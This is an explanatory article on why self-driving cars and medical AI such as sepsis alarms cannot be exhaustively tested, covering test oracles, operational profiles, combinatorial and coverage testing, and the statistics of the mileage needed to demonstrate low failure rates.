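# Why complex AI systems such as self-driving cars and medical AI cannot be fully tested, and what is done instead

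## What testing a safety-critical AI system means

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people. Engineers test it by running it in a simulator, on a closed course or in ordinary use, and judging whether it behaved acceptably. Tests are one of several reasons to trust conventional machinery. Sifakis (2026) notes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that this trust also rests on mathematical checks of the design, tolerance of component faults and known operating limits.

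Nobody writes down the rules by which a neural network recognises a pedestrian. A training procedure adjusts millions of numbers until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples, and engineers cannot tell from those numbers what it will do in a new case. More of the evidence that it is safe therefore has to come from tests. Sifakis gives the standard for safety-critical systems as a failure rate of the order of 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in roughly 11,000 years of continuous running.

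A driverless taxi and a hospital alarm for sepsis will serve as examples throughout.

### The driverless taxi

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a car without a human driver under stated conditions. The best-known one belongs to Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary whose taxis carry passengers in US cities with nobody at the wheel. According to Waymo (2024), its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidar units, six radars and a set of outside microphones, and can sense objects up to 500 metres away. Lidar measures the shape of the surroundings with laser light. Cameras detect signs and the colours of traffic lights, while radar measures speed and works in heavy rain or fog. The system also uses a detailed stored map.

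The learned part of a self-driving car's software plans its path. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses the sensor data into a picture of the objects around the car. Another, a model trained on both images and language, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead, where the lane may be clear but the car should still turn round. The software uses both to predict what other road users will do and generate possible paths for the car. A separate onboard layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer a hard backstop but also describes it as AI-based, so it needs testing too.

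The driving system outputs a trajectory, with a speed, a lane and steering movements, and the car carries it out. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote staff do not drive the car but answer requests from the system, which can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven US operators about remote assistance that month, also describes the system as responsible for the driving, while people give approvals or clarifications in confusing situations.

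### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis, a harmful overreaction of the body to infection, strikes an estimated 48.9 million people a year and kills about 11 million, according to figures cited in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024). Treatment works better the earlier it starts, but the signs vary considerably from patient to patient, so hospitals have installed software that monitors electronic health records and alerts staff.

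*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, a study of the Sepsis Watch programme at Duke University Hospital, describes one such alarm. Its model uses the patient's demographic details and earlier illnesses, as well as laboratory values, vital signs and medications as they change. Every hour it estimates the likelihood that the patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours. Epic Systems, a US supplier of health-record software, makes a more widely used product. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes its second version, which calculates a risk score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it.

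When the risk score is high enough, the software raises an alert, and a person has to act on it. In the two emergency departments that Boussina and colleagues studied at the University of California San Diego, the alert went to the nurse, who decided whether to call the doctor, and the doctor then decided on treatment. More than half of the nurses' responses were "Will Notify MD Immediately"; nurses closed about 6% of the alerts without giving a response. A test of the software alone therefore covers only the first step of this process, whereas the taxi's software turns sensor data into movement without waiting for a person to act.

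### Judging a single test

A system fails when it does not do what its task requires. Each test needs a way to decide whether the system failed, which testers call an oracle. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares oracles across several kinds of system. An assessor can judge a coin toss at a glance, but may need recorded data, a reconstruction of the event, a set of safety rules and expert review to judge an autonomous vehicle.

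The alarm's oracle is a definition of sepsis, which is less reliable than it looks because it depends on what clinicians did. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 criteria. Under their rule, a patient has a suspected infection if a clinician orders a culture of body fluid and, within a set window around that order, starts a course of at least two doses of antibiotics. The patient has sepsis if a standard score of organ dysfunction also worsens by two points or more between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it. A septic patient whom nobody cultured or treated does not count as a case, so the test would score the alarm as correct if it missed this patient and record a false alarm if it caught the illness.

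A test with a sound oracle can still check for the wrong thing. Engineers therefore distinguish verification, which checks a system against its written requirements, from validation, which checks that it does what its users and the world need. (In medicine, "validation" often has the narrower meaning of testing a model on new patients.) The Epic model shows how software can meet a written accuracy target and still give ward staff little new information. The 2026 article *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives a reported figure of 87% for its identification of high-risk patients. The figure fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Much of the score came from signs that the staff were already worried. Wong and colleagues point out that the first version took antibiotics as an input, and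 a doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually already suspects an infection.

### From single tests to a failure rate

One test concerns one situation. To say anything about future use, testers need to know which situations the system will meet and how often.

A system's operating conditions are the roads, speeds, weather, patients or settings for which it is designed. The car industry calls these conditions the operational design domain. Regulators can narrow them, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles did on 11 November 2026 when it barred Waymo's taxis from freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that two incidents led to the decision. In one, three cars entered an active construction closure. In the other, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

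The operational profile gives the probability of each kind of situation, which a list of permitted conditions leaves out. Two places can have the same list but quite different profiles. In the four US health systems that Wong and colleagues compared, for example, the share of hospital visits with sepsis ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%.

With a profile and an oracle in hand, the chance of failure is a weighted sum. In the simple case that Zhao sets out,

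probability of failure = Σ P(x) × F(x),

where x runs over all possible situations, P(x) is the probability of meeting situation x in use, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails there and 0 if it does not. Suppose a taxi mishandles every construction closure and nothing else. Where one trip in 10,000 meets a closure, it fails on one trip in 10,000. During a summer of roadworks, when one trip in 100 meets a closure, the same software fails a hundred times as often. Reliability belongs to a system and its use together.

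A failure rate expresses this chance per unit of use, such as a mile, an hour or a patient, and the unit matters. The Epic model produces 96 scores a day for each patient, so one wrong score in a hundred is very different from one wrongly assessed patient in a hundred. The rate also needs a definition of which failures count. A taxi that stops for no reason and a taxi that hits a cyclist have both failed, but safety engineers would want a separate rate for each.

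### Finding faults and estimating reliability

Testers can use the same track, simulator or patient records either to find and repair faults, the defects that cause failures, or to estimate how often the finished system will fail. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call the first debug testing and the second operational testing. In debug testing, engineers choose cases they expect to cause trouble, such as odd junctions, low sun or patients with several diseases. In operational testing, they draw cases from the operational profile, including routine ones, and observe any failures. Zhao compares debug testing to driving practice and operational testing to the driving examination. An instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, while an examiner wants to see something closer to ordinary driving, though no examination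 route is a true statistical sample of it.

A team can find and repair a great many faults and still have an unreliable product. E. Adams studied nine large IBM software products and found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. In a small calculation based on one of Zhao's, a program has 100 such faults and one fault that causes a failure every five years. The rare faults together contribute 100 × 1/5,000 = 0.02 failures a year, and the frequent one contributes 1/5 = 0.2, for a total of 0.22. Repairing all 100 rare faults would therefore only reduce the rate from 0.22 to 0.2 failures a year.

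| Repairs made | Failures per year before | Failures per year after |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 rare faults | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| The one frequent fault | 0.22 | 0.02 |

A team that makes a hundred repairs can leave a program failing ten times as often as a team that makes one. Neither team could work out from its list of repairs how often its program would still fail, because the list doesn't show how often each fault causes a failure and omits faults nobody found. The failure rate on a deliberately hard set of tests is no better guide, since it depends on how hard the testers made them.

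Rare faults still deserve attention in a safety-critical system. The sum above counts all failures equally, but a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of driving may be a fatal one. Rare faults also appear sooner in a large fleet. If a single car would show a fault once in 5,000 years of driving, a fleet of 3,000 taxis running around the clock would show it about every 20 months.

Frankl and colleagues compared debug testing with operational testing in a mathematical model where engineers fix every failure they observe, and found that either can produce the more reliable program. Operational testing tends to expose the most frequent failures early, while debug testing does better when testers guess correctly where the faults are. With careful sampling and statistical correction, one test campaign can both find faults and estimate reliability.

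Residual risk is the risk that remains after testing and repair, and engineers cannot tell from a repair how large that risk is. A repair may not remove the failure they saw, or may add a new one. Engineers usually assume otherwise, which Frankl and colleagues call "not necessarily true". In the freeway case, Paoletto reports that the California regulator acted because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones after corrective actions. Repairing a learned system often means training it further, which produces a new version whose failure rate nobody has yet measured.

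### Three meanings of "fully tested"

People who ask whether a driverless car or a medical AI has been fully tested may want any of three things, each examined in the sections that follow.

The strictest form of testing tries every possible input. Testing alone can prove that a system has no faults only if it is exhaustive, as Bertolino and Strigini write in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*. Testers could do this for a program with a few thousand possible inputs, but a car with 13 cameras has far too many.

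A more modest goal is to test every kind of situation. Engineers divide the operating conditions into scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus, and run at least one case of each. They can then report coverage, the share of scenarios tested. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, object that the residual risk is unknown even at 100% coverage. The scenarios depend on how someone chose to divide the conditions, and a car that passes one cut-in test may fail another at a slightly different speed. Coverage also doesn't measure how often each scenario occurs.

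"Fully tested" can also mean having a proven failure rate, meaning evidence that a given version fails less often than some limit under given conditions. Such a claim comes with a confidence level, which is how often the statistical method would give a correct bound if the whole test were repeated many times. This meaning allows for undiscovered faults as long as they seldom cause failures, and it is the only one of the three that quantifies the residual risk. Supporting the claim takes a great deal of evidence. The tests must match the operational profile, the oracle must judge correctly, and the analysis must reflect that a thousand miles on one road in one week's weather provide less evidence than a thousand miles in different places. Zhao adds that the claim holds only for the version and conditions assessed, so a software update or a change in traffic can invalidate it.

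## Why no set of tests can cover every situation

Suppose engineers describe every trip of a driverless taxi by 20 conditions, such as rain, lighting, road surface and the behaviour of the nearest cyclist, and allow four values for each. Rain, for example, might be absent, light, steady or heavy. That gives 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A simulator running one test a second would need about 35,000 years to run them all, and would have to start again after every change to the driving software.

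Faster computers help only up to a point. At a million tests a second, testing takes about 13 days, but ten more conditions raise that to more than 36,000 years. Four values also describe rain only crudely. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008) point out in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* that most software takes in continuous quantities with huge ranges, so testers who reduce each one to a few values leave out most situations.

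Most of these combinations are very rare. If heavy rain falls on one trip in 100, a traffic light is broken on one in 1,000 and a person walks in the road on one in 1,000, then all three coincide on one trip in 100 million, assuming they are independent. Researchers in automated driving call the shortage of such events in driving data the curse of rarity. There are so many combinations, however, that a large fleet will keep meeting one or another. Because each one is so rare, driving on public roads is a poor way to find them, as *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) notes. Testers therefore construct difficult situations deliberately.

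### Testing every pair

Software engineers met the counting problem long before neural networks, and their usual answer is to test a few conditions in combination at a time. The simplest version, pairwise testing, includes every pair of values in at least one test. Three conditions with two values each have eight combinations, but four tests contain every pair:

| Test | Weather | Light | Pedestrian ahead |
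|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | No |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Yes |
| 3 | Rain | Day | Yes |
| 4 | Rain | Night | No |

Any two of the condition columns together contain all four pairs of values. But no test puts a pedestrian in front of the car on a rainy night, so the tests would miss a fault that occurs only when all three conditions are present.

The saving is much larger with 20 conditions. There are 190 pairs of conditions, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, which makes 3,040 combinations. A single test covers 190 of them. Mathematicians call a set of tests that covers them all a covering array. *Profiles of covering arrays of strength two* (Colbourn and Torres-Jimenez, 2013) gives one with 26 tests for 15 four-valued conditions and proves a rule for building large arrays from small ones. When the rule is used to combine a 16-test array for five conditions with a 16-test array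 for four, four of the 32 tests are unnecessary, so 28 tests are enough for 20 conditions.

Engineers can also cover groups of three or four conditions, but this takes many more tests. The number of tests grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of conditions, v the number of values for each and t the size of the group. For 20 conditions with five values each, the reference chapter *Combinatorial Testing* reports that as few as 45 tests can cover every pair. Kuhn and colleagues needed 444 to cover every group of three and 3,019 for every group of four.

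Whether testing pairs of conditions is enough depends on how many conditions it takes to cause a failure. In a NASA database application that Kuhn and colleagues describe, a single value triggered 67% of the failures, and combinations of no more than two values accounted for 93%. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had earlier studied failures of medical-device software, and its *Our Research Program* reports that they involved one to four interacting variables.

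Pairwise testing did much worse on one module of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Researchers at Siemens had made 41 versions of the module and planted realistic faults in them. Pairwise testing detected 53% of the faults, and testers had to cover combinations of up to five conditions to detect them all.

### The missing specification

Kuhn and colleagues could run 17,000 tests on the aircraft module in a few minutes because they had written a formal specification, from which a program worked out the correct output for every test. Ordinary verification also depends on a specification, even if a less exact one. If a car is required to stop within a given distance from 50 km/h, an engineer can derive a test from that requirement and see whether the car passes.

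Nobody can write a specification for the part of a self-driving taxi's software that recognises pedestrians. "Detect every pedestrian" states the goal but doesn't define which patterns of pixels and laser reflections count as a pedestrian. It leaves open, for example, whether to count a person on an advertising poster or a child in a dinosaur costume. Developers have to use training examples instead of a specification.

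Without a list of requirements, engineers cannot check whether each requirement has a test. They also have trouble noticing what the examples leave out. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) mentions vision software that may fail to recognise a motorcycle because it is lying on the ground after an accident. A written definition of a motorcycle would be unlikely to exclude one in that position. Engineers usually respond to such failures by collecting more examples of whatever went wrong. Cummings doubts that they can keep doing this, because each new sensor and each new set of conditions requires much more data.

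### Deciding which answer was right

With or without a specification, a tester still has to judge whether each result is correct. Kuhn and colleagues call this oracle problem the most glaring of the practical difficulties, because a thousand test inputs are of little use to someone who cannot tell what the system should have done with them. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examines code written by language models and reports that tests also written by language models triggered between 25% and 78% of the faults but detected at most 10% of them. For the other triggered faults, the program went wrong during the test but the test did not register it.

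Li and colleagues show that the obvious rule for driving tests, failing a car if it hits something, can blame software unfairly or pass software that has shown no skill. A tester can have another vehicle cut in so sharply that no car could brake in time, and then blame the driving software for the crash. In an easy test, a car may reach a green light at a speed that lets it through, so nobody can tell whether the software read the signal or would have driven through on red.

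Excessive caution is harder still to judge. Apollo, one of the driving programs that Li and colleagues tested, waited in 12.7% of the test cases at a merge with a yield sign even though it had room to go. It hit nothing, so it would pass a test that checks only for collisions, but a traffic engineer might fail it because a car that stops without reason can cause trouble for the drivers behind.

In medicine, the correct answer is often known only later, and treatment can change it. When the sepsis alarm sounds, nobody yet knows whether the patient will meet the Sepsis-3 definition, because the organs may still get worse. Suppose the alarm leads a doctor to give antibiotics at once, and the patient's organs never deteriorate. By the definition, this patient did not have sepsis, so an analyst working from the records would count the alarm as false even though it was useful.

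Testers who don't know in advance what the correct result of a test should be can still catch some errors. They can look only for unmistakable failures such as crashes, or build checks into the program that flag impossible values. In one test of smart-card software that Kuhn and colleagues cite, built-in checks found 80 to 90% of the errors. Testers can also compare two tests that should have the same result. Li and colleagues report that driving software passed a test and then failed it after testers rotated the whole arrangement of vehicles on the map. The rotation left all distances and speeds unchanged, so at least one of the two results must be wrong.

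### Repeated runs and small changes

The count of 1.1 trillion includes only one run per case, which is enough only if the system behaves the same way every time. Many AI systems do not, because sensor noise varies, calculations finish in a different order, or the software draws random numbers. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) studied models that answer questions about photographs. The models were set to choose the likeliest word at every step, yet when the recorded failures of two of the models were rerun, about a tenth did not recur. Between 0.3% and 0.6% of a matched group of passes became failures when rerun.

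The probability that a system fails in a given situation can therefore be somewhere between 0 and 1, so a single pass is weak evidence that the system handles that situation reliably. A car that mishandles a particular junction one time in ten will pass ten runs in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Testers have to repeat each case, which multiplies a number of tests that was already too large to run.

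Engineers often predict how a conventional machine will handle an untested case from its behavior in similar cases, because a slightly different input usually produces a slightly different output. Learned vision systems do not always behave this way. Cummings describes an experiment in which four black and white stickers on a stop sign led a vision program to classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, and another in which changing a single pixel made a program mislabel an object. The experimenters searched for these changes on purpose, so their results do not indicate how often such errors happen on the road. But Cummings adds that naturally occurring conditions, such as snow on a lane marking or a branch across a sign, can also make the software fail.

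Li and colleagues tested whether driving software that passes a hard case will also pass easier ones. In one type of test, a car has to cross the path of another vehicle. If the car needs T seconds to reach the crossing point and the other vehicle approaches at the speed limit v, the car can go first only if the other vehicle is at least

x = T × v

away. With T = 4 seconds and v = 15 metres per second, the hardest case that the car can pass is a gap of 60 metres. (There must also be room to brake behind any vehicle on the far side.) A car that crosses safely at 60 metres ought to manage 70 or 90, and testers who could rely on this would need only a few tests near the limit.

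Testers could not assume that a program that passed a hard case would also pass easier ones. Of the eight openly available driving programs in the study, four were "end-to-end" systems, in which learned software turns sensor data more or less directly into driving. All four failed some cases that were easier than ones they had passed. This happened in between 1.7% and 7.3% of test cases for the manoeuvres affected. The other four programs were modular, with separate parts for tasks such as detecting objects and planning a path. Of these, only Apollo showed the same fault, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. LMDrive, an end-to-end program, merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When the testers added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both, although the extra car should have made no difference.

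Conventional testing relies on a similar assumption about time. If a car brakes from 50 km/h and stops short of an obstacle, testers assume it would also stop in the same place if it started from the halfway point at the speed it had there. One test then covers every state along the way. Li and colleagues call driving software determinate when this holds, and rational when its behavior is consistent between hard and easy cases. Most of the eight programs did not meet these requirements. Commercial systems such as Waymo's were not among them, so the percentages don't estimate how Waymo's cars behave. But the results do mean that testers must establish both properties for a given system before they can use either one to reduce the number of tests.

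### Failures between sound parts

Engineers can't rely on testing each part of a system separately, because a failure can arise from how two parts interact even when each works as intended. They also have to test the parts together, which involves far more cases. Ten parts with 1,000 cases each would need 10,000 tests if tested separately, but together they have 10³⁰ combinations.

Wan and Wang measured how often this happens in models that answer questions about photographs. They took 1,500 questions and damaged the image, the wording or both. They used five kinds of damage to the image and five to the text, each at four strengths, which gives 40 single changes and 400 combinations per question. For one photograph, a model correctly answered "Black" when the image was slightly blurred or when a few letters of the question were wrong, but it answered "Brown" when both changes were made.

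The two Qwen models answered many questions correctly both in their original form and under all 40 single changes, but failed 26 to 29% of these questions under at least one combination of changes. Testing only the strongest changes would have missed some failures. Of the questions the models also answered correctly under all 25 combinations at maximum strength, they failed 11 to 14% under at least one milder combination. Pairwise arrays of 25 tests, which cover pairs of changes evenly, found only 53 to 57% of the vulnerable questions. The same number of tests, ordered by where other models had failed, found about 80%.

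The parts of a system can include people. Cummings recounts a collision between a driverless shuttle and a tractor-trailer that was backing up very slowly. The truck driver did not know the shuttle was driverless and expected it to back up too, as a human driver would, but it could not drive in reverse. A test on an empty course would not have shown the problem, because it depended on what the truck driver expected. Something similar can happen on a hospital ward, where a correct sepsis alert may reach a nurse who is rightly busy with a sicker patient.

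### Measures of coverage

Since testers cannot run every possible test of an ordinary program, they measure code coverage, the share of statements or branches that ran in at least one test. Low coverage is a clear warning because code that no test has run may contain undetected errors.

Code coverage is nearly meaningless for a neural network, because almost every input runs the same lines of arithmetic. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a substitute, neuron coverage. A neuron here is one of the small computing units of the network, and it counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test:

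neuron coverage = covered neurons ÷ all neurons.

In the DeepXplore experiments, a handful of inputs reached 100% code coverage but less than 34% neuron coverage, so neuron coverage seemed harder to satisfy, at least at first. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) describes a demonstration in which 25 random images of handwritten digits brought neuron coverage to 100%, though the demonstrators also gave small artificial values to neurons that had stayed inactive.

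Researchers have since proposed many refinements. Some divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and count how many the tests reach, while others measure how far a test departs from the training data. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines one of the most elaborate, a leading measure of how widely the neurons' outputs spread. Its coverage score can fall when tests are added. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance, a standard measure of spread, is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's designers dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In the paper's experiments, changing the order lowered the score by as much as 10.42%.

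A coverage score is useful for safety only if test sets with higher scores expose more errors, and most evidence from neural networks suggests that they do not. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) examined 200 test sets of 1,000 images each for one image-recognition network. It compared each set's coverage with its share of adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the network err. On a measure called sign-sign coverage, the correlation was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer of the images that cause errors. Five other measures in the study showed no moderate or strong positive correlation either. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) tried a partly different group of measures and concluded that they are "not a good indicator of fault detection".

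Coverage may still help engineers look for faults. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that generating tests to raise coverage was less effective than calculating which changes to an input would most increase the network's error. However, retraining the network on tests from the second method did not fix the faults that the coverage method had found, which suggests that the two methods find different faults.

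Coverage measures for driving count situations instead of neurons. *WM-Cov* (2026) scores a set of simulated drives on categories such as operating conditions, risk and the behaviour of other road users. It also counts pairs of categories, on the grounds that driving failures often come from an interaction between context and behaviour. As with scenario coverage, the score depends on which categories people choose, but it also depends on how they weight them.

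### Whether assurance needs exhaustive tests

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) concludes from such difficulties that tests of deep learning, the technique behind large neural networks, cannot give regulators the guarantees they expect. For cars and drugs, regulators use causal theories to connect the cases they test with those they do not. They crash a car at, say, 50 km/h and infer that it will also protect its passengers at lower speeds, because physics implies that a slower crash involves smaller forces. Drug regulators similarly use theories of how the body handles a drug when they decide which patients to include in a trial.

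Stanovsky and colleagues argue that no such theory exists for deep learning. A network may use any pattern that works on its examples. Some models learned to answer "yes" to every question containing "Do you see a", whatever the picture showed. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing whether a talking toy refuses dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help" and no safe one does, a toy that has only learned to react to that word will get a perfect score. They conclude that nobody can know whether a benchmark, "regardless of its size", indicates how the model will behave in future. They would require human oversight wherever the stakes are high.

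NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* argues that although exhaustive testing is nearly always impossible for software in general, testers only need to cover the combinations that trigger faults. All or nearly all the failures NIST studied involved six factors or fewer, so, according to NIST, testing every combination of four to six factors can give very strong assurance. Kuhn, who did much of this research, and his co-authors were more cautious in 2008 and called the results "not conclusive".

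This reply is convincing for a program with a few dozen settings, but much less so for a learned vision system, whose inputs are millions of pixel values with no agreed list of factors. *TestifAI* (2026) states as an assumption of its method that most failures involve few factors. Wan and Wang could list their factors, but there was still little to gain. They had four (the kind and strength of damage to the image, and the same for the text), so covering every group of four would have meant running all 400 combinations.

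Statistics provides a stronger reply. A pollster doesn't need a theory of how people decide to vote, because a random sample represents the voters it came from. Similarly, if testers draw cases at random from the operational profile and judge each one correctly, they can put an upper limit on the failure rate without knowing how the network works. The size of the test then matters a great deal, so "regardless of its size" goes too far. Stanovsky and colleagues concede that approved drugs have side effects nobody can explain. Their objection still applies to hand-composed benchmarks, like the one for the toy, and to any claim about conditions outside the sample.

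A system that passes one test can also fail another, even an easier one, as the experiments of Li and colleagues confirm. The experiments suggest that this problem depends partly on design, since three of the four modular programs never failed a case easier than one they had passed. Li and colleagues think that strong guarantees are impossible at present, and they urge developers to build driving software that is rational and determinate from the start, so that a few well-chosen tests can represent many others.

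A failure rate provides less information than the guarantee a crash test gives. In Wan and Wang's experiment, among questions that had passed every single-change test, fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed. A random sample of those combined tests would have estimated that rate well, but it would not have shown that more than a quarter of the questions had failures, or which ones.

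## How much operation it takes to demonstrate a low failure rate

The lower the failure rate testers want to demonstrate, the larger the random sample of real use they need. For road deaths, the sample has to cover hundreds of millions of miles.

### A run without failures

Let p be the probability that a car fails on any one mile, and treat every mile as a separate trial. The car completes one mile without failing with probability 1 − p, and n miles in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a failure and its engineers want to claim that the failure rate is below p. If the claim were false, the chance of such a clean record would be at most (1 − p)ⁿ. The confidence level of the claim is what remains:

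C = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Solving for the number of miles gives n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. At 95% confidence the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −3, so

n ≈ 3/p.

A hospital that wants to show with 95% confidence that its alarm software fails for fewer than one patient in 1,000 needs about 3,000 patients in a row without a failure. For 99% confidence, it needs about 4,600.

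A 95% confidence level means that a car with a failure rate exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of producing a record this clean. It does not mean that the car is 95% likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on what people knew about the car before the test, which the formula doesn't include.

Cars that meet the limit often fail this test. A car that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of completing 3/p miles without a failure, and even a car ten times better than the limit has about a one in four chance of at least one failure over that distance.

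### Miles needed for a driverless car

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this arithmetic to road deaths. US road crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the formula requires 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock report that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the requirement to about 64 million miles.

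The required mileage is lowest when no deaths occur during the test. If one death occurs, supporting the same claim takes about 435 million miles.

Their second calculation asks how many miles it takes to estimate the rate itself. If a fleet has x deaths in n miles, the estimate is x/n, and its 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x as a share of the estimate. A margin of 20% therefore requires

x = (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths.

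At the human death rate, the fleet of 100 cars would drive 8.8 billion miles over 400 years before 96 deaths occurred. A safer car would need even more miles because deaths would be rarer. By the same formula, a sepsis alarm that misses one septic patient in ten would reach 96 misses after about 960 septic patients, so a hospital can measure frequent errors quite quickly.

The third calculation asks what it takes to prove that a car is better than human drivers. Write H for the human death rate and λ for the car's. If the test must have no more than a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the car better, the mileage is

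n = λ × (1.645 ÷ (H − λ))².

For a car that is 20% safer than people, this gives about 5 billion miles. But a car that really is 20% safer would pass such a test only half the time. Statisticians call this chance of passing the power of the test. To raise it to 80%, Kalra and Paddock replace 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842, which gives about 11 billion miles. Their RAND Corporation report includes both figures, and later writers do not always use the larger one. For example, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) compares its results with the 5 billion.

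| What the test has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The car is 20% better than human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

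The miles needed depend on the square of the difference between the two rates, so a smaller improvement takes far more driving to demonstrate. Showing that a car is 5% safer than human drivers would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as exact and permanent, which makes all these figures too low. People don't report every crash, and the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A regulator who required only that the car be not much worse than human drivers could accept fewer miles.

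The conclusion that developers cannot demonstrate safety through test driving alone was about small test fleets before release. A fleet of 3,000 taxis, the size of Waymo's, would cover 275 million miles in about five months of nonstop driving, and 11 billion in about 17 years. At least the 275 million miles are now within reach, but a company can collect them only by putting thousands of cars on the road, which the test was supposed to justify.

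### Earlier results for aircraft software

Engineers had run into the same arithmetic with aircraft computers. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took a system that may fail with a probability of only one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is then about 10 billion hours. Testers can run several copies at once, and the expected wait for the first failure is 10 billion hours divided by the number of copies:

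| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure also gives a very poor estimate of the failure rate, so a proper test would take longer. Butler and Finelli of NASA thought that testers could seldom afford more than ten copies, and argued that redundant software would not remove the problem.

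Sifakis gives a standard of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for safety-critical systems. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence takes 300 million hours of operation without a failure. A fleet of 3,000 taxis, all running the same system around the clock, would accumulate those hours in about 11 years.

Systems that act rarely are quicker to test, provided that a computer can run the tests faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's requirement takes over a million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, 31.7 years at one input an hour, and 16 days at one a month. Flight control needs at least ten inputs a second, so this did not help them. The sepsis alarm is more like the systems that act rarely, because it calculates only a few scores an hour for each patient. A computer can work through years of stored records quickly, so the number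 of patients is likely to limit a hospital's testing before computer time does.

Testers repair the faults they find, and they might hope to predict the final reliability from the trend in failures. Reliability growth models do this by fitting a curve to the failures observed so far. Butler and Finelli tried one on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In the first program, the probability of failure per input had dropped from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of repair. On the fitted curve, each repair cut this probability to about a quarter of its previous value. To meet the flight requirement, the testers would have to remove 23 faults, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the wait for the last fault would be between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the curve holds far beyond the data.

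Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures for a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total test time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units.

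They also worked out what a perfect record is worth to someone who starts with no opinion about the system. If it has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

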